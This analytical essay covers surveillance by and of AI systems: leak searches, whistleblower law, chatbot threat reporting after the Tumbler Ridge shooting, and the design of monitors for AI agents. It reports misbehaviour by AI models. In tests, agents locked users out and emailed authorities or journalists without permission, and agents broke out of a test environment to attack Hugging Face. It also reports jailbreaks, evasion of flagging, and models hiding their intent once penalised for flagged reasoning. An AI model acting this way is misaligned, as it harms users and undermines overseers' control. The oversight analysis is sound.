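Companies have long been able to search their own email, but somebody had to choose the mailboxes and keywords. A language model can search everything at once and find information however it is worded. At OpenAI, that would include most of what people say to each other about work. Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* reports that, according to former employees, everyone at the 3,000-person company uses Slack constantly.

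### The security case

AI companies have better reasons than most employers to watch their staff. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without any monitoring or access limits its developer imposes. The developer can't get the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, described 38 ways to attack model weights, some of which depend on insiders.

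A company can get much of the same protection by monitoring its model weights instead of its staff. It can keep few copies, log every access, require two people to approve a transfer and limit how much data can leave the building. None of these measures involves reading anyone's messages, so under *Bărbulescu* a European employer that reads staff messages might have to explain why they weren't enough.

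Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Closer monitoring of staff laptops might have caught him sooner, but it would also have recorded a great deal about colleagues who had stolen nothing.

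### What whistleblower laws protect

People with access to a dangerous AI model are often the ones who know it is dangerous. Outsiders depend on them for information because companies treat so much about their systems as trade secrets. For this reason, the law professor Sonia Katyal calls for stronger whistleblower protection in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Until 2024, OpenAI also required departing staff to promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested shares. It has since dropped that policy, and both companies have adopted whistleblower policies.

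California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that build the most advanced models. It protects them when they report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It probably covers a safety researcher but not a designer who sees the same test results. A more general California law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is illegal, but a dangerous model may not break any law.

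SB 53 doesn't protect whistleblowers who go to the press. EU law sometimes does, for example if they first reported the problem to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act.

These laws mostly forbid retaliation, which can happen only after a company knows, or thinks it knows, who made the report. They do much less to stop the company from identifying that person.

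### A search for a leaker that finds a whistleblower

In a hypothetical case, a news site publishes the results of a safety test that an AI company in San Francisco had kept secret. Sixty employees had opened the document containing the results. The security team gives the article to an AI tool that can search emails, chats and file logs. The tool ranks one safety engineer as the most likely source because she copied four paragraphs of the document into an email to an outside address two days before publication.

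The address belongs to the attorney general's office. The journalist's real source photographed his screen with his own phone, so the log records only that he opened the file, as 59 other people did. The tool's facts about the engineer are correct, but it has identified the wrong person. It has also revealed to her employer that she contacted a regulator.

If no rule covers the search itself, which is close to the current position in California, the company may generally read the email because it owns the system, but it cannot lawfully fire her for the report. If she sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. It will probably say that she broke its policy on sending documents outside the company. She may win, perhaps years later, but her colleagues will have learned much sooner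 that the company can see who writes to the attorney general.

A ban could help, but its wording matters. In May 2026 the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), a bill on workplace surveillance, still forbade employers to infer information about workers "engaging in activity protected by state or federal law". That clause isn't in the final law. Even if it were, the company could argue that it had been looking for a leaker and that the tool had merely found an email. A ban on any use of AI to search staff messages would be harder to get around. It would protect the engineer's email, but the company couldn't use the tool when it suspected an employee of selling secrets to a competitor. The file log would still show that the engineer had copied the four paragraphs.

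A safeguard would have to take effect before the search. An outside lawyer could remove every message to a regulator, a lawyer or the company's own reporting channel, run the tool on the rest, and give the company a name only if there was evidence of contact with a journalist or a competitor. If the lawyer removed those messages after the ranking, the engineer would still top the list, and the lack of a stated reason would be conspicuous. The filter would miss messages to a regulator's private phone number, and the lawyer would depend on the company for payment. But the company could still investigate the leak, and the engineer would have a reasonable chance of staying unnoticed.

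California's human review rule wouldn't help her when it takes effect. This kind of review catches the tool's mistakes, but a manager who checked its work would find that she had sent the paragraphs outside.

A European court would ask whether the company had warned staff about such searches and why it hadn't started with the file log. The EU's whistleblower rules also require penalties for anyone who hinders a report, though a company could say it was only investigating a leak.

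SB 53 requires the largest developers to let safety staff report dangers internally and anonymously. If the engineer had made such a report from her work laptop, the security team's tool might have found it too.

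## What limits apply when an AI system watches the people who use or run it?

An employer can read what staff write on its network, and the company behind a chatbot can read most of what its customers type. OpenAI and Anthropic scan those conversations for dangerous uses and sometimes call the police. The company decides what to scan for and whom to tell, but an AI agent that comes across fraud while doing someone's accounts could also decide on its own to report it. An organisation could also use an AI system to watch its own leaders, who normally give the system its orders.

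### How providers scan conversations

In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said its software picks out users who seem to be planning to harm others and sends their conversations to a small team trained in the company's usage policies. The team can ban the account. If it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. The company said it was not reporting users who might harm only themselves, to respect their privacy.

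Anthropic runs software that checks conversations with Claude against its usage policy. Under terms it published in 2025, it may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven years.

These arrangements include human review and some limits on what the scanning can be used for, but no judge or outside body has to approve it. The Fourth Amendment doesn't require approval either, because it restrains the government and not a company that searches on its own initiative. Police who receive a referral may therefore learn things they would otherwise have needed a warrant to get. Canadian privacy law also lets companies decide whether to disclose. Firms "may" disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*.

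### What OpenAI saw before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, why the company didn't tell the police about the account. Software flagged it in June 2025, and reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to report it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't report it, because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two of the reviewers did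 see a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. The company found it only after her name became public. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, *Mother Jones* reported in September that ChatGPT had advised her on that account to describe violent scenarios as fictional so that she would "never get flagged again". OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment. If the report is accurate, the ban may have left OpenAI knowing less about a dangerous user than before.

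Nobody can be sure that a referral to the police would have saved anyone. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one phone call would have prevented the attack. But the Diario Las Américas opinion column *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía* notes that the police already knew the attacker and had visited her home over her mental health. They had once removed guns from the house and returned them to their lawful owner, but they had never had the main gun she used at the school. Still, a warning about planned violence would have given them a reason to go back.

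### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI had loosened its criteria by the time O'Leary wrote. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. The company also promised to set up a direct line to Canadian police and to get better at detecting banned users who come back.

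Solomon said in March that OpenAI would also recheck older flagged cases, but the company didn't confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). By September, his office said OpenAI had undertaken a review of past cases, but it was too early to call the company's measures sufficient.

The government introduced Bill C-34 in June. According to Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, it would require chatbot companies to publish the criteria they use, "if any", for telling the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and how many times they did so. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people (Geist, 2026). The bill doesn't oblige companies to report users to the police, but a review after five years would recommend whether to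 add that duty (Geist, 2026). The new regulator could meanwhile issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*.

British Columbia's government wants more than this, and insists on "clear, enforceable expectations" for reporting credible threats in a statement carried by Fraser Valley News Network (2026). The bill, the *Safe Social Media Act*, was at second reading in the House of Commons in August (Parliament of Canada).

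American courts could create a duty before Canada's Parliament does. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in California federal court over the shooting. One plaintiff relies on a California rule that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the cases, arguing that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

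### A duty to report or a ban on scanning

The account that OpenAI flagged in June 2025 would have fared differently under different laws.

| Rule | What would probably have happened to the account |
|---|---|
| Ban on scanning everyone's conversations | OpenAI would not have noticed it unless somebody complained |
| Company decides, as in 2025 | OpenAI bans it and tells nobody |
| Company decides but publishes its criteria, as in Bill C-34 | The same, though outsiders could have criticised the threshold beforehand |
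| Duty to report imminent threats | Possibly the same, because OpenAI didn't think the threat was imminent |
| Duty to report any credible threat | OpenAI reports it if it accepts its reviewers' view, along with many harmless users |

The number of harmless users matters because people planning attacks are so rare. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning an attack. Software catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, so reviewers receive about 10,040 cases. If they pass on 30 of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, the police get about 130 names, and about 100 of those people have planned nothing. A lower threshold for referral would catch some of the ten real cases that the reviewers dropped, but officers would visit many more people who were writing crime fiction or venting.

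The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that software can't reliably tell a novelist from a murderer. He thinks a credible threat shows up only in a pattern across many sessions. Looking for such patterns would probably reduce false alarms, but the company would have to store and link more of everyone's conversations. People might also stop using chatbots for mental health support if they feared their thoughts could reach the authorities, according to the same article. Some of them would be the people a crisis service most needs to reach.

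Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that a duty to report chatbot users to the police would presumably spread to email and cloud storage, since nearly everything people write passes through some company. But a chatbot, unlike an email provider, responds to a threat and may advise the user on carrying it out. That is a good reason to regulate what the chatbot says, but a weaker reason to send the user's words to the police.

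A reporting duty can also discourage monitoring, because a company that can be punished for failing to report threats it knows about has a reason to look for fewer of them. Penalties for what chatbots say give companies a reason to monitor more. An Epoch Times opinion article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, predicts that the bill's fines will lead companies to monitor more conversations and tell the police more. The bill doesn't require companies to search for harmful content, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*.

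EU law already distinguishes reporting suspected crimes from searching for them. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, companies that host users' content must tell the authorities if they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but governments may not order them to monitor everything. It is unsettled how far these rules cover private conversations with a chatbot. American law on child abuse images makes a similar distinction. There is also a constitutional reason for it, because if the government forced companies to scan, a court might treat them as government agents and apply the Fourth Amendment.

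A narrow duty to report credible threats seems easier to defend than a duty to search for them or a total ban on scanning. It could apply once a trained reviewer concludes that a threat is credible, so that a manager couldn't privately overrule the reviewer. An outside body would also need to check a sample of the cases that companies didn't report, since no one can tell from published totals whether those decisions were sound.

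### Anthropic's tracking of protests and threats

According to *The San Francisco Standard*, a man told Anthropic's Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police but, citing its own policy, refused to show them the messages. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, described the case in *The American Prospect* in 2026.

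Boguslaw also reports that Anthropic tracks protests. On a podcast, one of its security managers said that Samdesk, a risk detection company, had given an hour's warning that a demonstration would start early. Staff then took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the global threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime.

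Anthropic didn't respond to the *Prospect*. In July it had told *The Wall Street Journal*, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and said this helps it notice escalation early. The *Journal* reported that Anthropic was tracking several people before they took part in incidents it reported to police.

Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, which is a harsh term for helping an executive avoid a crowd. His evidence on protests comes from outside alerts and a job advertisement, and he doesn't show that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for activists. It is also unsurprising that a company would report a message about a rifle a few months after Tumbler Ridge. Anthropic withheld the text, so the police had to obtain it through legal process. That protects users, but it also left officers to rely on the company's summary.

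The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic was the threatened party, the investigator and the keeper of the evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether it would report a threat against a stranger as readily as one against Amodei. A company that keeps files on its critics and also stores their conversations could easily combine the two. Requiring the company's security staff to get outside approval before searching customers' conversations would address this.

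### An agent with two masters

In all these cases, a person decided whether to contact the authorities. AI agents can send emails themselves, so an agent could contact the authorities before anyone at the company knew.

An employee who reports wrongdoing usually has one employer, but an AI agent has at least two masters. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls them the producer, which built the agent, and the user, whom it serves. The producer can inspect and change the agent's inner workings, while the user can only watch what it does and perhaps adjust some of its behaviour. The agent can observe the user's behaviour but mostly can't observe the producer's, so it is best placed to report on the user, the less powerful of the two. The producer can also retrain the agent if it reports something unwelcome.

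Slavkovik and colleagues apply different rules to the people who use an AI system and the people who run it. They treat a report on a user as a breach of confidence that, like a doctor's, needs an exceptional justification. They discuss a smart speaker that overhears plans for a terrorist attack and a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's bedroom, and they favour very strong privacy inside the home.

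They reserve the word "whistleblowing" for reports on the producer. One of their examples is the software that asks website visitors for consent to data collection. If it noticed that the site was collecting data from people who had refused, it would first tell the producer, then an independent auditor, and then a regulator if nothing changed. In an urgent case it could skip the producer. Before treating a report as protected, an institution would check that the agent had proper access to the evidence, that the evidence didn't contradict the claim, and that the agent had used an authorised channel. The institution would also give the agent a pseudonym. A pseudonym may help an agent less than it helps a person, because a producer that suspects one copy can alter them all.

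### How often models contact the authorities

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested it in invented scenarios where users were committing serious wrongdoing. When the model had access to a command line and was told to "take initiative", it frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement.

Agrawal and colleagues studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They gave agents office tasks whose files contained evidence of misconduct, and counted how often the agents tried to pass it on without the user's permission. The rate varied widely between model families. It rose when the instructions urged the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. So a rate measured in one set-up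 is a poor guide to how the same model will behave in another office, and an employer could raise or lower it by changing a sentence in the instructions.

Other tests found that AI models sometimes misjudge what to report. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test others in simulated situations. In these tests, some models tried to report companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea.

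OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules against their models reporting the people who use or run them to outsiders without authorisation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says they shouldn't act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once other options have failed, but asks Claude to "basically rule out" doing so without authorisation for now. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no system for handling such reports. Claude may use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority to do so, and it can always decline to help.

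The case against this caution is that an AI agent may be the only witness to wrongdoing. If it finds falsified safety data from a drug trial and only stops work, the company can give the job to a more compliant model. People would blame a human accountant who found falsified records and did nothing more than stop work.

An AI agent often lacks context that a human accountant would have. It may see only six files out of sixty, or be looking at a training exercise. Someone could also plant a false document to provoke a report against a rival. Even a very low error rate adds up. If agents carry out ten million tasks a day and wrongly accuse someone once in a million tasks, they would make ten false accusations daily.

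The law isn't ready for AI systems that report wrongdoing. Whistleblower statutes protect people, and Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether the EU's directive would protect an engineer who built an agent to make reports. They also think the law must settle who is liable when a report is wrong. Until it does, an authorised channel inside the organisation is safer, but it is least useful when the people in charge are the wrongdoers.

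### AI that refuses to help with a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the British research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove a check on people who try to seize power. They have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop them if enough refuse to help. If AI systems do that work instead, the check disappears unless the systems refuse too. The report therefore proposes that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, even if a head of state or the developer's own chief executive orders it, and monitor its use so that somebody hears about suspicious requests.

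Claude's constitution contains part of this proposal. It forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. It also rules out unauthorised reports, so Claude should refuse to help an executive who is plotting to seize such power, but should report the plot only through a channel the company has set up.

Refusal works only if the model recognises what it is being asked to do, and a study of surveillance requests suggests that models can't be relied on to do this. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (October 2026), Hussain tested 110 prompts on the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May. Half were plain requests, and half were jailbreaks, which disguise a request, for example as fiction or an official exercise. One person read every answer and judged whether it gave substantive help.

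| Type of request | Answers with substantive help |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 33 of 55 (60%) |
| Plain request, including a second try with a jailbreak phrase after a refusal | 41 of 55 (75%) |
| Jailbreak | 40 of 55 (73%) |

ChatGPT explained how to bug a flat and outlined a product to predict which employees would make formal complaints. It helped with 11 of 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, but with only 8 of 18 about disinformation and censorship. Of the 40 jailbreaks that worked, 35 produced an answer that neither gave a legal or ethical warning nor suggested a more private alternative.

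Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error to see what the system could produce, so these figures aren't rates for surveillance requests in general. Some prompts, such as a request to plan a large camera network, could come from an ordinary security firm. The plain requests also asked for a single paragraph or a piece of code, and Hussain didn't compare the answers with what a web search would find. Still, in the study ChatGPT often treated surveillance as a routine technical problem. Someone planning a coup might likewise present it to a model as a series of requests for databases, schedules and access lists.

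Scanning conversations can catch some misuse that a chatbot fails to refuse. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests abroad, as Hussain notes. A ban on scanning would protect everyone who uses chatbots, including people who use them to spy on others.

### Who receives the flag?

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company asks its best model to make the next one secretly loyal to him, and a monitor flags the request. If the alert goes to the security team, he can dismiss them. The board can usually dismiss him, unless he controls its votes. A government agency has the power to investigate, but the head of government might be part of the plot, or might use the alert as an excuse to take over the company's systems. If the request came from a head of government, the alert would have to go to a legislature or a court,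 and few of either could assess it quickly.

An alert about an executive is harder to suppress if it goes at once to several recipients who don't answer to the same person, such as a board committee and an outside inspector. The record should also be stored where the executive can't edit it. But more recipients make leaks more likely, and a false alert could ruin a career or give a rival a pretext for a takeover. An alert should therefore start a human inquiry rather than automatically lock anyone out.

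Privacy is a weaker objection to this kind of monitoring than to monitoring the public, because it would cover only a small number of powerful people and only their official use of AI. If 500 leaders and senior staff each made 20 requests a day, and the monitor wrongly flagged one request in 10,000, there would be about one false alert a day. Investigators could examine each one properly, which no team could do if the monitor covered 100 million users.

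The company's leaders would still control the engineers who maintain the monitor. An executive who planned to misuse the company's AI could first have those engineers retrain the monitor to ignore him, so it would alert no one.

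## What changes when AI systems watch each other, or the watched party builds the monitor?

Whoever builds a monitor decides what it covers and who reads its alerts. An executive who wants to avoid being monitored may not have to order anyone to retrain the system, because its builders may have left out his conversations from the start. None of these decisions requires anyone to lie. The New Orleans police log of face searches, for example, was accurate but incomplete.

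AI developers have this conflict of interest on a large scale. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that technology companies fund or carry out much of the research on AI security and safety, and compares this with the years when tobacco companies sponsored most research on the health effects of smoking. AI is in one way harder to study independently, because outsiders can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, whereas anyone could buy a cigarette and test it.

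### Four versions of the conflict

| Arrangement | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A company checks itself | A developer reviews its own training runs | A serious finding delays a product, so managers have a reason to doubt it |
| Staff build the tool that watches them | Engineers maintain software that reads their sessions with coding agents | They can exempt their own team or set its alert threshold high |
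| A model reviews a model from the same developer | One OpenAI model reads another's work | Both may overlook the same things |
| A model helps write its own monitor | A coding agent edits the software that will check coding agents | The model's mistakes become the monitor's mistakes |

Managers and engineers have something to lose from an alert, so it helps to give the monitoring to somebody who doesn't. But an honest outsider who uses the same monitoring model will still miss whatever falls in a blind spot it shares with the model being watched.

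OpenAI's internal coding agents can already inspect the code behind their own safeguards and in some cases try to change it, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

Software companies have long barred programmers from approving their own changes. A similar rule could let a coding agent propose a change to its monitor but require a person to write the tests and decide whether to accept the change. Following the rule will become more expensive as agents write more of the code, and companies will be tempted to let another agent approve the changes.

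### What happened when plants could no longer choose their auditors

The best evidence on the conflict of interest that arises when the watched party builds the monitor comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hire and pay themselves. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings. This happened despite safeguards that looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

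Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions and changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
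- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, and auditors knew that each had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

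Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Someone who cites Gujarat in favour of independent selection should also accept central payment and repeat measurements, since nobody tested independent selection alone.

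The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A plant emits something every day, so an inspector who returns a week or two later can take a comparable reading. Serious misconduct by an AI agent is rare. If 1 in 100,000 of the sessions a monitor has cleared contains serious misconduct, an inspector who rereads 10,000 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of finding any. She would learn more by adding test cases that the monitor's builders haven't seen and counting how many the monitor catches.

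Gujarat's plants cut pollution partly because the regulator punished the worst offenders. An accurate report about an AI company would have less effect if nobody could act on it.

### Why American auditors may not build what they audit

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars a firm that audits a listed company from providing it with certain other services at the same time, including designing or implementing its financial information systems. A firm that did both would be checking its own work.

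The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets a company build its own accounting system and pay its auditor, but it puts a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. A separate oversight board decides who may audit and can impose fines. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere, including Sarbanes-Oxley, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

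Direct evidence for banning auditors from designing their clients' financial systems is weak. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared American companies that had to correct their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that didn't. They found no significant link between corrections and the fees auditors received for designing financial systems, though they did find one for miscellaneous other services. Corrections are an imperfect sign of bad auditing, because an auditor too close to its client may never demand one.

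The alternative to an independence rule is disclosure, perhaps with a second opinion. An auditor could design the system, tell investors so, and let another firm review the result. This keeps the people who know the system best, but it works only if readers can judge what those people wrote. An independence rule is easier to enforce because an inspector needs to know only who built the system and who is checking it. But it excludes some competent people, and AI evaluation doesn't have many.

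A literal copy of the American rule would let an AI company build and run its own monitor, which the company has to do anyway because the monitor must work in real time. The rule would bar whoever sold or designed the monitor from certifying that it works.

### A log of the agent is also a log of the user

EU data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so it gives an AI model no right to object when a company reads everything it produces. Most rules on insider threats were also written for "a person" or "personnel". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that a model with access to classified files may therefore fall outside them. They recommend that the US government monitor such models continuously, as it does people with security clearances.

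But an agent works on somebody's instructions, so monitoring the agent can also mean monitoring that person. According to Tarre, OpenAI's monitor reads the whole conversation in the company's standard internal coding tools, including the employee's messages. The log shows what the employee asked for, when, and how many attempts it took. If the company kept the log to catch misbehaving agents, a manager could later use it to compare programmers, or a security team could search it for the source of a leak, as OpenAI reportedly does with staff emails and Slack messages.

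The safeguards for monitoring workers should apply to the employee's half of the log. A German works council would have a strong claim to be consulted, since the software can monitor staff whatever its purpose. OpenAI's human reviewers see only the conversations that its monitor flags, so they see less of their colleagues' work. This doesn't restrict what the company may do with the stored logs.

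Keeping good evidence about agents can also conflict with privacy. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended storing agents' records in a form nobody can alter, such as in write-once accounts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Investigators need unaltered records, but data protection law requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs. A company could meet both requirements by replacing employees' names with codes and setting the records to expire on a fixed date.

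### How OpenAI's models review its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system in which its model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the work of coding agents that its staff used. The model read each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigned it a category and a severity, and sent suspicious cases to people. In five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 produced moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest level. Tarre reports that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the system.

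These figures count what the reviewer flagged. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the system missed in ordinary use. It also said the reviewer had flagged every session employees had separately reported. That is reassuring, but employees tend to report conspicuous problems, which software is also likely to detect.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month OpenAI said its monitoring had focused on internal use and large training runs, and hadn't covered all the work in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. By November the monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

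In the newer system, small detectors check signals inside the model as it runs and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine what the monitored model wrote and did. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

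The 30-minute rule is good because a team that isn't sure has to stop. But the research team may badly want its run to finish, and all three teams work for the company, which loses time when a run stops early. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies are further removed from the research team, but they still depend on the company for information.

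OpenAI has published two results. When it replayed records of the Hugging Face incident through the expanded monitor, the monitor raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. In September, when a model reached the internet during training, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September case is better evidence because the engineers who expanded the monitor after July already knew what had happened in the Hugging Face incident.

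### Two monitors with the same blind spot

A company worried about missed incidents can add a second monitor. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of serious incidents. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of serious incidents get past both. If the second monitor misses 80% of the incidents the first one misses, 10% × 80% = 8% get past both.

| Out of 1,000 serious incidents | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
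|---|---|---|
| The first monitor misses | 100 | 100 |
| The second monitor, tested alone, misses | 100 | 100 |
| The second monitor catches, of those the first missed | 90 | 20 |
| Both monitors miss | 10 | 80 |

Someone who tested each monitor separately would find the same 10% miss rate in both columns and could believe the pair was eight times safer than it is. The company has to test both monitors on the same incidents and count how often they fail together. A less accurate second monitor can even be the better choice. If it missed 30% of incidents, but independently of the first, only 30 out of 1,000 would go undetected by both.

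The 80% is invented, but there is reason to expect some overlap between models from one developer. They may share training data and methods, and developers sometimes train a new model on an older one's output. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

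Answering exam questions is very different from monitoring, so that study doesn't show how often two monitors would miss the same incident. But it suggests that buying the second monitor from a competitor would help less than it seems. A person, or a simple rule that blocks certain actions whatever the model's explanation, may be less likely than another advanced model to miss the same incidents as the first monitor.

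### A ban that protects the monitor

OpenAI also limits which of its automated systems may read a model's reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and monitors check these steps for signs of trouble. In a training stage called reinforcement learning, an automated grader, often another model, scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Under OpenAI's rule, these graders shouldn't see the chain of thought.

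OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. If a grader penalises written plans to cheat, training makes those plans less common, whether or not it reduces cheating.

This ban stops the grader from reading the model's thoughts so that they stay useful to the monitor, whereas most surveillance bans protect whoever is being watched. It has no exception for good purposes and needs none, because a grader that penalised only dangerous thoughts would spoil the evidence a monitor needs most.

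OpenAI accidentally broke the rule while training several models that it later released. It discovered this when it built a system to scan past training for such mistakes. A similar accident at Anthropic affected 8% of training episodes for three of its models. Here too, enforcing the ban required a detector, and the company bound by the rule had to build it.

OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little damage, and showed its evidence to Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He struggled at first to assess some claims because crucial facts were missing, and OpenAI then answered his most important questions. But it still withheld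 the amount of training, which is commercially sensitive and which he needed to rule out subtler damage.

He also wrote that the post is "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes OpenAI picked its facts to reassure people. Disclosure and review worked fairly well here because the company volunteered bad news and answered questions. A company that did neither would have given him nothing to review. Redwood Research also warns against focusing only on this rule, because a model can pick up uninformative reasoning in other ways, such as from an older model's output.

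### Outside evaluators on OpenAI's terms

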